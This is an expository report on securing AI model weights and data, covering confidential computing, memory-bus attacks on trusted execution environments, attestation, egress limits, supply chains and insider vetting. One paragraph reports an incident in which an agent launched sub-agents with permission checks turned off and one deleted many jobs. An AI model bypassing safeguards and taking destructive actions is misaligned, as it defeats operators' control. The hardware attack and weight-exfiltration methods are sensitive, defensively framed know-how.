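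Asad and Grunseid isolated this effect with a probe, a small program that imitates the steps of a language model without the software that normally surrounds one. It made about 181 submissions per step. With the protection on, a step took 6,358 µs instead of 2,644, a slowdown of about 3.7 milliseconds. The submissions account for

181 × 12 µs ≈ 2,200 µs

or 2.2 milliseconds, which is about 60 percent of the total. The paper treats the submissions as the whole explanation, but its figures leave 1.5 milliseconds unaccounted for. Part of the difference may be that 12 µs is a minimum. The same team measured about 31 µs per submission on a setup with all eight accelerators, and about 20 µs would explain the entire slowdown.

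The remedy is to capture the whole step in advance as a single unit, so that the host submits one command instead of 181. When the probe did this, a step took 2,589 µs with the protection on and 2,500 µs without it, a difference of 4 percent. Real serving software cannot always capture the whole step. vLLM, a widely used program, splits the step at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, and still makes about 185 submissions. With the protection on, it lost a third of its throughput when handling eight requests at once. Larger batches reduce the loss because each step does more work for the same fixed overhead.

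The 34 to 39 percent losses have another cause. After each step, the server copies the new token back to the host. Normally the accelerator starts the next step during the copying, but the protection forces it to wait. A software change that moves the copying to a background worker almost eliminated this loss, but in June 2026 the change was not yet standard in released versions. A company that turned on the protection without this change could therefore lose a third of its capacity unnecessarily.

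Software cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators. A model spread over several accelerators exchanges a lot of data while it reads a prompt and much less for each token it writes, so the slowdown shrinks as answers get longer. With eight accelerators and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the performance loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. Encryption would add little to the time needed to write a long discharge letter, but it could slow a service that reads whole patient records and returns a one-word billing code considerably more. Training slows down more because it involves heavy exchanges at every step. The 10 to 13 percent range excludes one training run that used 8-bit numbers and took 24 percent longer.

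Other tests broadly agree on the cause of the slowdown but not on its size. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but its own test of the newer B300 found throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Yin and Wang (2026), of the vendor Phala, measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on two kinds of Blackwell accelerator, including the B300. They also blame the link between the virtual machine and the accelerator, because the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of normal speed. All three tests come from companies that sell confidential computing, so Phala's less flattering numbers are more persuasive for anyone who has not tuned the software.

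Confidential mode also turns off some of the tools engineers use to time and examine programs on the accelerator, because those tools could leak protected data. Without them, faults are harder to diagnose, and the operator may not see some signs of a break-in.

### Why many machines are harder than one

Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, but developers train frontier models on thousands. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly and send the contents to another server. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go from the accelerator to its host, across the network to the other host, and then to that host's accelerator, with encryption and decryption along the way.

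That detour could be slow. On the test server, the encrypted path between the host and one accelerator carried about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single processor core did nearly all the encryption. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed toward the accelerator to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Such a bottleneck matters little when a server loads its weights once and keeps them for weeks, but a great deal in training, where machines exchange updates at every step. It would also affect companies that use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers, since the first group has to pass its intermediate results to the second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown in training or in this split setup.

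A standard called TDISP removes the need for a staging buffer. It lets a protected virtual machine check a device, such as an accelerator or network card, and then give it direct access to protected memory over an encrypted link. The processor, the device and the operating system must all support it. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained its first support for the link encryption and device checks in February 2026, and more is due in later versions.

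Larger protected units would also help. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, encrypts every data connection within the rack. One rack can hold a very large model, so a developer could answer requests without sending the weights outside it. Training on a cluster of 20,000 accelerators would still send data between racks, because the cluster would need 278 of them.

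### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is a different approach, in which the server never has readable data. The server calculates on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result that only the key's owner can read. Homomorphic encryption would fit under advanced cryptography in the UK program.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks a small random number r and a larger random number q, and computes

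c = m + 2r + p × q

To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and looks at the remainder, which is m + 2r. If the remainder is odd, the bit was 1.

If the key p is 101, then with r = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. With r = 4 and q = 5, another 1 becomes 514. A server that doesn't know the key can multiply the two and return 366,996. The owner divides this by 101, gets a remainder of 63 and reads the odd number as 1, which is the right answer for 1 × 1. But if the server multiplies 366,996 by itself, the remainder is 30, and the owner wrongly reads the even number as 0.

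The calculation failed because the random part grew with each multiplication until it was larger than the key. Real schemes use far larger numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted data, which shrinks the random part without revealing the contents. Refreshing takes a lot of computing, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Homomorphic calculations have typically taken thousands of times as long as ordinary ones or longer, while a well-configured TEE adds a few percent. Some steps in a language model also use functions other than addition and multiplication, and the server has to approximate those functions.

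The main advantage of homomorphic encryption is that the customer does not have to trust the chip, its maker or the people with physical access to it. Someone who probes the server's memory finds the customer's data only in encrypted form. But the simplest arrangement protects only the prompt and leaves the developer's model weights readable on the server. It also does not prove that the server used the right model, which takes a separate kind of proof. For now, homomorphic encryption is much better suited to small calculations on very sensitive data, such as a simple risk score for one patient, than to running a frontier model.

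The Confidential Computing Consortium's reply to the British call did not mention computing on encrypted data. Under advanced cryptography, it discussed post-quantum encryption, which protects stored and transmitted data against future quantum computers. That would stop an eavesdropper who records a hospital's traffic today from decrypting it years later, but it would not let a server compute on data it cannot read.

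### Who uses it now

The largest known deployments protect consumers' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services on confidential computing. According to the essay, these services do not give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that detect abuse.

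There is less evidence about frontier models' weights. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a white paper on how to serve a model while protecting its weights, but a design does not show how many of a company's servers follow it. Developers also use many kinds of chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and Google's did not yet support confidential computing when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* compared them. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so can target the least protected machines.

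NVIDIA is now selling confidential computing directly to frontier AI developers. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News reported that on October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run models on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies and on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents it as a way for frontier developers to expand across data centers around the world. NVIDIA has also published a blueprint for installing a developer's model on a customer's own machines. A hospital, for example, could then keep its patients' details in the building without being able to see the developer's weights.

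Governments have a similar use for confidential computing, since an agency with classified data does not want the developer to see the data, and the developer does not want the agency to copy the model. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts the public sector and defense among the main customers, but in its reply it names no government that uses the technology for AI, and the British program is still at the research stage. An agency that installed a model this way would also have the server in its own building, so the developer would have to rely on the hardware to resist people with unlimited physical access.

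## Physical attacks on confidential computing

The hardest attacker to stop is someone who can open the server. A hacker on the network has to go through the host's software, which confidential computing blocks from protected memory. But a technician at the rack can attach equipment to the wires between the chips, where the processor's access rules do not apply and only encryption protects the data.

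Physical attacks on confidential computing matter most when the customer does not trust the company that runs the data center, because its staff can reach every machine. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that people with such access could defeat the protection on Intel and AMD servers with cheap equipment.

### Why repeated values give secrets away

Most of a server's working memory is on modules that plug into slots near the processor. With confidential computing on, the processor encrypts data before sending them to these modules. The encrypted result C, called the ciphertext, depends on a secret key K, the memory address A and the data M:

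C = E(K, A, M)

The formula includes the address, so the same data produce different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program writes a yes-or-no answer to the same address four times while a device on the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory) records the traffic. The last column shows what the device would record if the encryption also changed with every write.

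| Answer written | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext that changes every time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7F | 7F |
| No | 3A | C4 |
| Yes | 7F | 19 |
| Yes | 7F | E2 |

The observer cannot decrypt 7F, but can see that the first, third and fourth answers match. Anyone who learns that the first answer was "yes" then knows all four. The last column does not show which answers match.

This works best on data with few likely values, which Intel (2025) calls "low entropy" data. Secret keys are easier to read this way than much ordinary data, because software that signs with a key often handles a small set of predictable values in an order that depends on the key.

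Intel accepted this weakness so it could protect more memory. Its earlier protection for PCs produced a new ciphertext at every write but covered at most 512 megabytes. The server version stopped doing this so it could cover a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

### What one stolen key can do

TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They attribute an earlier cost figure of around $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues.

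On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the wires. The software followed the usual advice for preventing leaks, which is to make running time independent of the secret, but this did not help because the values still repeated.

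The result on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors was more serious. The team extracted the processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, an attacker can go beyond stealing one server's data and sign an attestation report describing a protected machine that does not exist. In the hospital example, the attacker could use a forged report to get the key to the weights from the developer's key service until Intel learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

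The stolen key also undermined NVIDIA's protection, although the team did not break into an accelerator. The customer relies on the virtual machine to check the accelerator's report. With a forged processor report, ordinary software can pose as the protected virtual machine and present a genuine accelerator report from another computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection, so the operator could read the prompts even though a user would have seen a valid check.

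Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory had come out a month earlier. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes one by researchers from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue. KU Leuven announced the other, Battering RAM, with the University of Birmingham. Of the protections in the table, Intel's SGX covers a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP cover whole virtual machines.

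| Attack | Memory | Protection it broke | What the device does | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of passively observing it, and on Intel servers it let the researchers read and write protected data. It works because the processor does not check whether the data it reads from an address are the data it last stored there.

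The attacks are also quick. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is mildly reassuring at best, because KU Leuven says an attack like Battering RAM leaves no trace.

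### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that these physical attacks fall outside their threat models, which define the attacks their products are meant to stop. Intel noted that it had described the limits of its server encryption in 2021. The encryption offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against someone with physical access, so Intel did not assign the September attacks a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

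NVIDIA's position is less clear. It acknowledged the findings and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. NVIDIA had promised more in its threat model than Intel or AMD had in theirs. Its white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks and set a goal that devices on memory and accelerator connections "cannot leak data or code". But NVIDIA left protecting the host's memory to the processor makers, who do not cover such devices, and a customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily have missed this gap.

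The processor makers' reply is a fair description of their products, since no chip can resist every attacker and they had published the limits years earlier. It is a much weaker answer to the threats that governments worry about. On RAND's scale, a hobbyist, the weakest class of attacker, has up to $1,000 to spend, which is enough to buy the equipment for TEE.fail. Getting to the server is harder, but a maintenance technician already has that access. A foreign intelligence service can recruit the technician or, if the data center is on its own territory, order the owner to let its people in. The exclusion of physical attacks therefore applies to insiders and states, the attackers that SL3 to SL5 are supposed to stop.

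The risk of physical attacks also conflicts with how companies sell confidential computing. NVIDIA tells AI labs that rent dedicated machines that the infrastructure's owner "remains outside the runtime trust boundary". But the owner can physically open those machines. On a server with an affected Intel or AMD processor, NVIDIA's claim holds against the owner's system administrators but not against a technician with the right device. Chuang and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's own processors.

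Some engineers never accepted the goal of removing the host from the trust boundary. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, as calling it a bad idea. Glaze sees the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Current hardware can plausibly meet this more modest goal in a well-guarded building.

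### Changing the hardware

The direct remedy is to make each ciphertext fresh, for example by adding a counter v that goes up with every write:

C = E(K, A, v, M)

The same value at the same address now encrypts differently each time, which defeats the pattern-spotting in WireTap and TEE.fail. An integrity check detects tampering. The processor uses a secret key to compute a short code for each block of data and stores the code with the block. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data.

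NVIDIA already uses both methods on the link between host and accelerator. They add little overhead there because messages arrive in order, so both ends can count them. Memory is harder to protect because the processor may read any block at any time, so it needs a separate counter for each one. There are too many counters to keep on the chip, and if they are stored in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter together with the old data and the old authentication code.

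One solution is to protect the counters with a tree of checks whose top stays inside the processor. If each check covers eight items below it and data come in 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes need eight levels of checks and a terabyte needs twelve. In the worst case, a single read triggers a dozen more reads. Keeping recently used checks on the chip avoids most of that work, but the scheme also uses extra memory. If each block has an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte code, protecting a terabyte takes another quarter of a terabyte, not counting the rest of the tree.

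Some cheaper fixes give partial protection. Intel says that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would not stop a device that only records traffic, because recording changes nothing that the integrity check could detect.

Servers already in use will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot fix the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) still described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Intel had discontinued the PC version with the stronger encryption, partly because it was slow.

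Another approach is to keep secrets off the exposed wires. The H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot where an attacker could insert a device. The draft SL5 standard would decrypt weights only inside the accelerator, and TEE.fail is a good argument for that rule. To get the rule's full benefit, operators would need a key service that encrypts the weights' key for the accelerator itself, not for a virtual machine that reports having checked the accelerator.

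Connections between accelerators would still need protection. In the H100's Protected PCIe mode, they carry unencrypted data. An answer in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this data. The attacker would need a rare type of analyzer and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might cause errors that the user would notice. The answer describes the mode as deliberately trading security for speed.

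Tamper detection could make any of these attacks riskier. A sensor in the case might erase the server's keys when someone opens it. But data-center staff regularly open servers to replace failed parts, so they would need a way to switch the sensor off, and a dishonest operator could use it too. The sensor would therefore have to alert the customer, whose key service would then withhold keys from the machine until someone the customer trusts had inspected it. Researchers are also working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual post describes this work as a four-year program.

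### Tying a report to a guarded building

Until the hardware changes, the practical defense is to keep attackers away from the servers. According to the Ritual post, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An outsider would struggle to get 15 minutes alone with a machine there.

Data center guards do not help if the customer is unknowingly connected to a machine somewhere else. An attacker can buy a server, steal its attestation key at home and use the key to pose as a protected server in a well-known cloud. When the post appeared, Google's attestation for Intel and AMD virtual machines included no Google signature to show that the machine was Google's. The author could run Google's published firmware on a private server and get a report that looked the same. Timing checks cannot replace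 such a signature, because an attacker with a copied key can defeat them.

Sakurai proposes that the organization managing a machine vouch for it. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the chip maker's certificate ties the attestation key to that identifier.

1. The organization reads the identifier from each of its processors, checks it against the maker's certificates, and signs a certificate that contains it.
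2. A customer checks a server's attestation report in the usual way.
3. The customer then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the organization's certificate.

A thief with a stolen key can forge any report, but only under the identifier of the machine the key came from. If the organization has not certified that machine, the check fails. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organization can also withdraw a server's certificate when it sells the machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

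Sakurai's company, Acompany, developed the prototype, so its comparison with rival schemes is not neutral, but the differences it lists are fairly concrete. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) designed one rival, Data Center Execution Assurance, in *Proof of Cloud*. It uses a TPM, a separate security module that stores keys and measurements, to link a virtual machine to a cloud company's site.

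| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors | Probably closed to other organizations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors | Relies on Intel's own identifiers and software |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD and, so far only in emulation, Arm | Still a prototype |
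| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Reading the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and TPMs have had flaws of their own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations with a shared registry | Machines the members have verified | Checking each processor in person is slow |

Intel's scheme has progressed fastest. According to the Ritual post, the scheme's tools had not yet shipped, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was distributing the scheme with its standard attestation software. Any hosting company with Intel servers could now adopt it.

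None of the five schemes solves the problem of a customer who distrusts the operator. A cloud company's signature shows that the machine belongs to the company, but does not protect the customer from the company's own staff. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organization's machines. The certificate also records who manages a server, but not whether anyone has opened it since. A developer could do somewhat better by sending its own people to inspect and seal rented servers, then certifying those processors itself, though this would still depend on somebody noticing a broken seal.

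### Remote attackers, insiders and states

Confidential computing is worth having against remote attackers. Someone who takes over the host's operating system remotely cannot attach a device to the memory bus, so the software inside the protected area becomes the more likely way in. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, that extracts the secret seed behind the chip's attestation keys. A stolen attestation key therefore does not always mean that somebody opened a server. Customers can respond by refusing attestation reports from that generation, as long as newer processors do not have the same flaw.

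The risk from insiders depends on whether they have physical access to the hardware. A cloud administrator who works only through software faces nearly the same barriers as an outside hacker, but has a few extra ways in. For example, the host gives a virtual machine hardware configuration tables, which contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs. The Ritual post describes an attack, BadAML, that uses this code to reach protected memory. Attestation can detect tampering with these tables if it covers them and the customer has trustworthy values to compare them with. Current Intel and AMD servers offer little technical protection against a technician with access to the circuit board, so the defense is staff vetting, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a machine alone.

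A state that has to break in over the network is a stronger version of the remote attacker, but one that controls the building poses a different problem and may not need a device at all. The Ritual post warns that a government could secretly compel both the cloud company and the chip maker. Its example is the national security letter, a secret US demand for records, of which the government issued over 11,000 in 2023. This is a poor example because these letters cover only limited kinds of records, such as subscriber details. The underlying concern is sounder, because Sakurai notes that processor makers know either the attestation keys or the secrets used to derive them, so a government with power over the maker could try to obtain them. NVIDIA says it destroys all copies of its H100 accelerators' private identity keys during manufacture, which leaves less for anyone to demand.

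Running a model in more countries gives attackers more opportunities to steal its weights. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance per year of a successful physical attack, ten sites would have an 18 percent chance per year of at least one theft. More sites can help a developer detect tampering, because it can send the same request to several and compare the answers, but this cannot make stolen weights secret again. For weights that a foreign state badly wants, a developer should therefore choose a few sites whose owners and staff it has good reason to trust, and use confidential computing there as a second barrier.

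## Protecting data-center networks, suppliers and staff

A thief can steal a model without opening a server. An intruder can copy the weights over the network, a supplier can install equipment with a backdoor, and an employee can misuse the access their job requires. Saboteurs can use the same routes to stop the machines.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Someone who has broken into a server still has to get the weights out of the building. An outbound limit, also called an egress limit, caps the speed at which data can leave. If the weights fill M bytes and the connection carries R bits per second, copying them out takes

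time = 8 × M / R

because each byte has eight bits. One terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The limit applies however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

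A slow transfer gives staff more time to notice a theft. If they have a 1 percent chance of spotting it on any given day, the thief has a 39 percent chance of finishing unnoticed when the copying takes 93 days (0.99 to the power of 93), but a 94 percent chance when it takes six.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on data leaving the computing environments that hold its model weights. It considered them more experimental than its other new measures and expected to tighten them over time. Engineers had to find out what data were leaving and why, an early benefit that also helped them detect intrusions.

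Ordinary customer traffic makes the limits hard to tighten. In one scenario in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that each customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million customers would then need 30 gigabytes a day, an average of 2.8 megabits per second. If each customer also received a one-megabyte image, the total would pass a terabyte a day. A thief who disguised stolen data as a tenth of that traffic could take a terabyte in ten days.

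Thieves can also compress the weights before stealing them. Companies already compress models, but only as far as they can still run them efficiently. A thief can accept more damage from compression and repair the copy later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues found that this approach can shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability.

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
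|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |

The last column is the least certain because the team's main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. The team compressed that model about 16 times with little loss, and larger models seemed easier to compress, so a developer should base its limit on the compressed size.

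Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text compresses very well, so a developer that compresses its replies can serve the same customers under a lower limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model should send out only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so that an intruder cannot send data unprompted. Brown and colleagues favor hiding a mark in the weights, which is cheap and could identify a stolen copy, though only after the theft.

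Limits on outbound data protect model weights because the weights are large. They do little to protect a page of research notes or a secret key, which a thief can send out in a fraction of a second, and nothing to stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Letting only checked data through

A network with no outside connection is safer still, but developers need to bring training data in and send answers out to customers. A cross-domain solution is a set of devices that sits between two networks with different levels of trust and passes only data that meet fixed rules.

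In the hospital example, a gateway could accept a request for a discharge letter only if it is plain text below a certain length. The gateway would copy the text into a new message and discard the original, along with anything hidden in its formatting. It would run similar checks on the reply. Some designs use data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other only a light sensor. With one diode for requests and another for replies, an intruder cannot use the incoming link to pull data out.

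The UK government lists "commodity" cross-domain solutions first among its research areas, which suggests it wants standard products instead of custom systems for a few agencies. US guidance quoted in the SL5 draft says the most advanced filters are generally not available off the shelf. An AI service would also need filters that can keep up with its traffic.

Checking the format of data does not reveal whether the content is harmful, because a poisoned training document may be ordinary text. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and having people review what the software flags. They acknowledge that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Cross-domain devices are therefore much better at preventing theft than at keeping sabotage out of the training data.

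### Watching the inside of the cluster

Companies usually concentrate their security equipment at the edge of the network, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards, found that these internal links have no points where a security device could inspect the data, and that existing monitoring methods may not be able to handle the volume. If a link carries a terabyte per second, it can transfer a one-terabyte model in one second.

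An intruder could use these links to spread from one server to the next, or to move the weights to a machine with a looser limit on outbound data. The UK program is seeking better ways to detect both. Encryption, which the SL5 draft requires on links between accelerators, makes this harder because a monitor on the wire would see only which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. That could reveal a storage server that suddenly receives terabytes it has no reason to hold, but not a small change to the data.

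Checkpoints need the same attention. Developers save these copies of a model during training so they can resume after a failure, but a thief could carry one off. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strict controls on checkpoint storage, and the highest level of protection for the management network.

Another UK research area is telemetry, the collection of records from the whole system. An engineer's login at midnight, a read of an old checkpoint and a rise in outgoing traffic may each look normal, but together they warrant investigation. The call for information asks which records are useful and which are feasible to collect at scale.

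An incident described in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) shows why gaps in these records matter. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm that. New controls would very likely have blocked the bypass, but monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

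Operators also have to decide how to respond to alarms. Pausing a cluster of 20,000 accelerators costs $60,000 an hour at a hypothetical $3 per accelerator-hour. A company can afford that for a serious warning, but staff who face several false alarms a day will soon be tempted to ignore them.

### Power and cooling controls

Small industrial computers run a data center's pumps, chillers, power supplies and fire systems. An attacker who controls them can stop the AI service without accessing a server. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for data-center developers, reports that in October 2026 attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures. It says the affected stores had to throw away stock.

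AI servers leave less time to react than a supermarket freezer. Suppose a rack gives off 100 kilowatts of heat and holds 100 kilograms of cooling water. It takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, so if the system stops removing heat, the water warms by

100 / (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.24 °C per second

or 30 degrees in about two minutes, ignoring the heat that the metal absorbs. Servers normally slow down or switch off before they overheat, so the likeliest result is an outage, not ruined chips. A long training run would lose the work done since its last checkpoint.

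WilmerHale reports that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored groups positioning themselves in American critical-infrastructure networks to cause disruption in a crisis or conflict. Such an intruder may do nothing visible for years, and limits on outbound data will not reveal one who takes very little. The guide gives no example of such a group inside an AI data center, but an attacker in the local power or water company's network could disrupt the site from outside.

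Operators can isolate building controls from the office network and the internet, let maintenance companies connect only for scheduled jobs, and make sure staff can run pumps and breakers by hand. Safety cutoffs that do not depend on the control software are especially useful because they still work when an attacker has taken it over. Backup generators help only if the attacker cannot switch them off through the same system. The SL5 draft still lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire systems as an open question.

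### Foreign equipment and contractors

WilmerHale advises companies to address the risks of foreign suppliers before they buy equipment. At the planning stage, a developer should find out where its power, cooling, control, security and network systems are designed, built, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns each vendor.

Who updates and services equipment may matter more than the country on its label. A foreign factory has one chance to tamper with a cooling controller before shipping it, while a service company with a remote connection can change its firmware for as long as the contract lasts. Buying an American brand offers little protection if a firm in a hostile country writes the updates.

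The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, may examine a minority stake in a data-center project or a site near a listed military installation. WilmerHale recommends planning time for these reviews and writing each supplier's security duties into its contract.

The SL5 draft supplies most of the checks for the later stages.

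| Stage | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A vendor answers to a foreign government | Trace ownership, manufacturing, updates and service |
| Purchase | A subcontractor ignores the security terms | Require subcontractors to accept the same terms |
| Construction | A worker hides a device or leaves a gap in a wall | Inspect walls and cable routes before workers close them |
| Delivery | Someone has swapped or altered a part | Test a sample, and X-ray critical parts |
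| Operation | A repair visit or update brings in malicious code | Escort visitors, and check updates before installing them |

A data center is hard to secure during construction because many people from different firms enter the site before its locks and cameras work. Vetting all of them as thoroughly as permanent staff would take a long time, so it makes sense to focus on the people who install control systems and on the rooms that will hold the model weights.

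Buyers have limited power to refuse a supplier. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only a few companies make the key AI hardware, which weakens customers' bargaining position. Thiergart and colleagues ask for several suppliers only where that is feasible. They are stricter about encrypting traffic between buildings, for which they want two devices in series from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

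The US government could ban certain suppliers itself. According to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), the Commerce Department has power over technology supply chains that involve countries of concern and had signaled interest in rules for data centers, but it had not finalized any by June 2026.

### Employees who already have access

The basic defense against insiders is least access, which means giving people only the access their work requires, and only for as long as they need it. For example, a researcher who studies a model's answers does not need to be able to copy its weights.

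To access model weights at Anthropic, an employee must log in with a physical security key, explain the request and get a colleague's approval. The permission expires automatically. Requiring approval stops a hacker who has stolen only one account, and it forces a dishonest employee to deceive or recruit a colleague. It works less well if colleagues approve requests out of habit or if the employee can choose who approves. Assigning the approver at random would help with the second problem.

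According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's security standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, although two-person approval makes theft harder for them too. The August report lists the same ten security measures, including outbound limits and hourly logins for privileged accounts. It withholds caveats about six of them without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell where the weak points are.

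Vetting looks for people who might misuse their access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most staff would only have their legal status confirmed and their names checked against government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would also answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who can move model weights or turn off safeguards would face the most thorough investigation.

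Limiting intensive checks to staff who can reach the weights reduces the number of honest people wrongly flagged. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service, and the check catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. Checking everyone would flag one or two spies and about 100 honest employees. Checking only the 50 people who can reach the weights would wrongly flag two or three. Spies outside that group might remain, but they would not have access to the weights.

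Privacy law limits what companies can find out about job candidates. In California, an employer that orders an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would avoid tipping off a spy, but an honest candidate could be rejected because of a mistake and never learn what it was.

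Vetting can also make companies lose the researchers they most need. Just Security cites a CSET finding that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company's foreign employees lost access to them. Researchers who expect such treatment may go elsewhere, and China is recruiting AI researchers. Judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality would reduce these losses and improve security, since foreign intelligence services can recruit citizens too.

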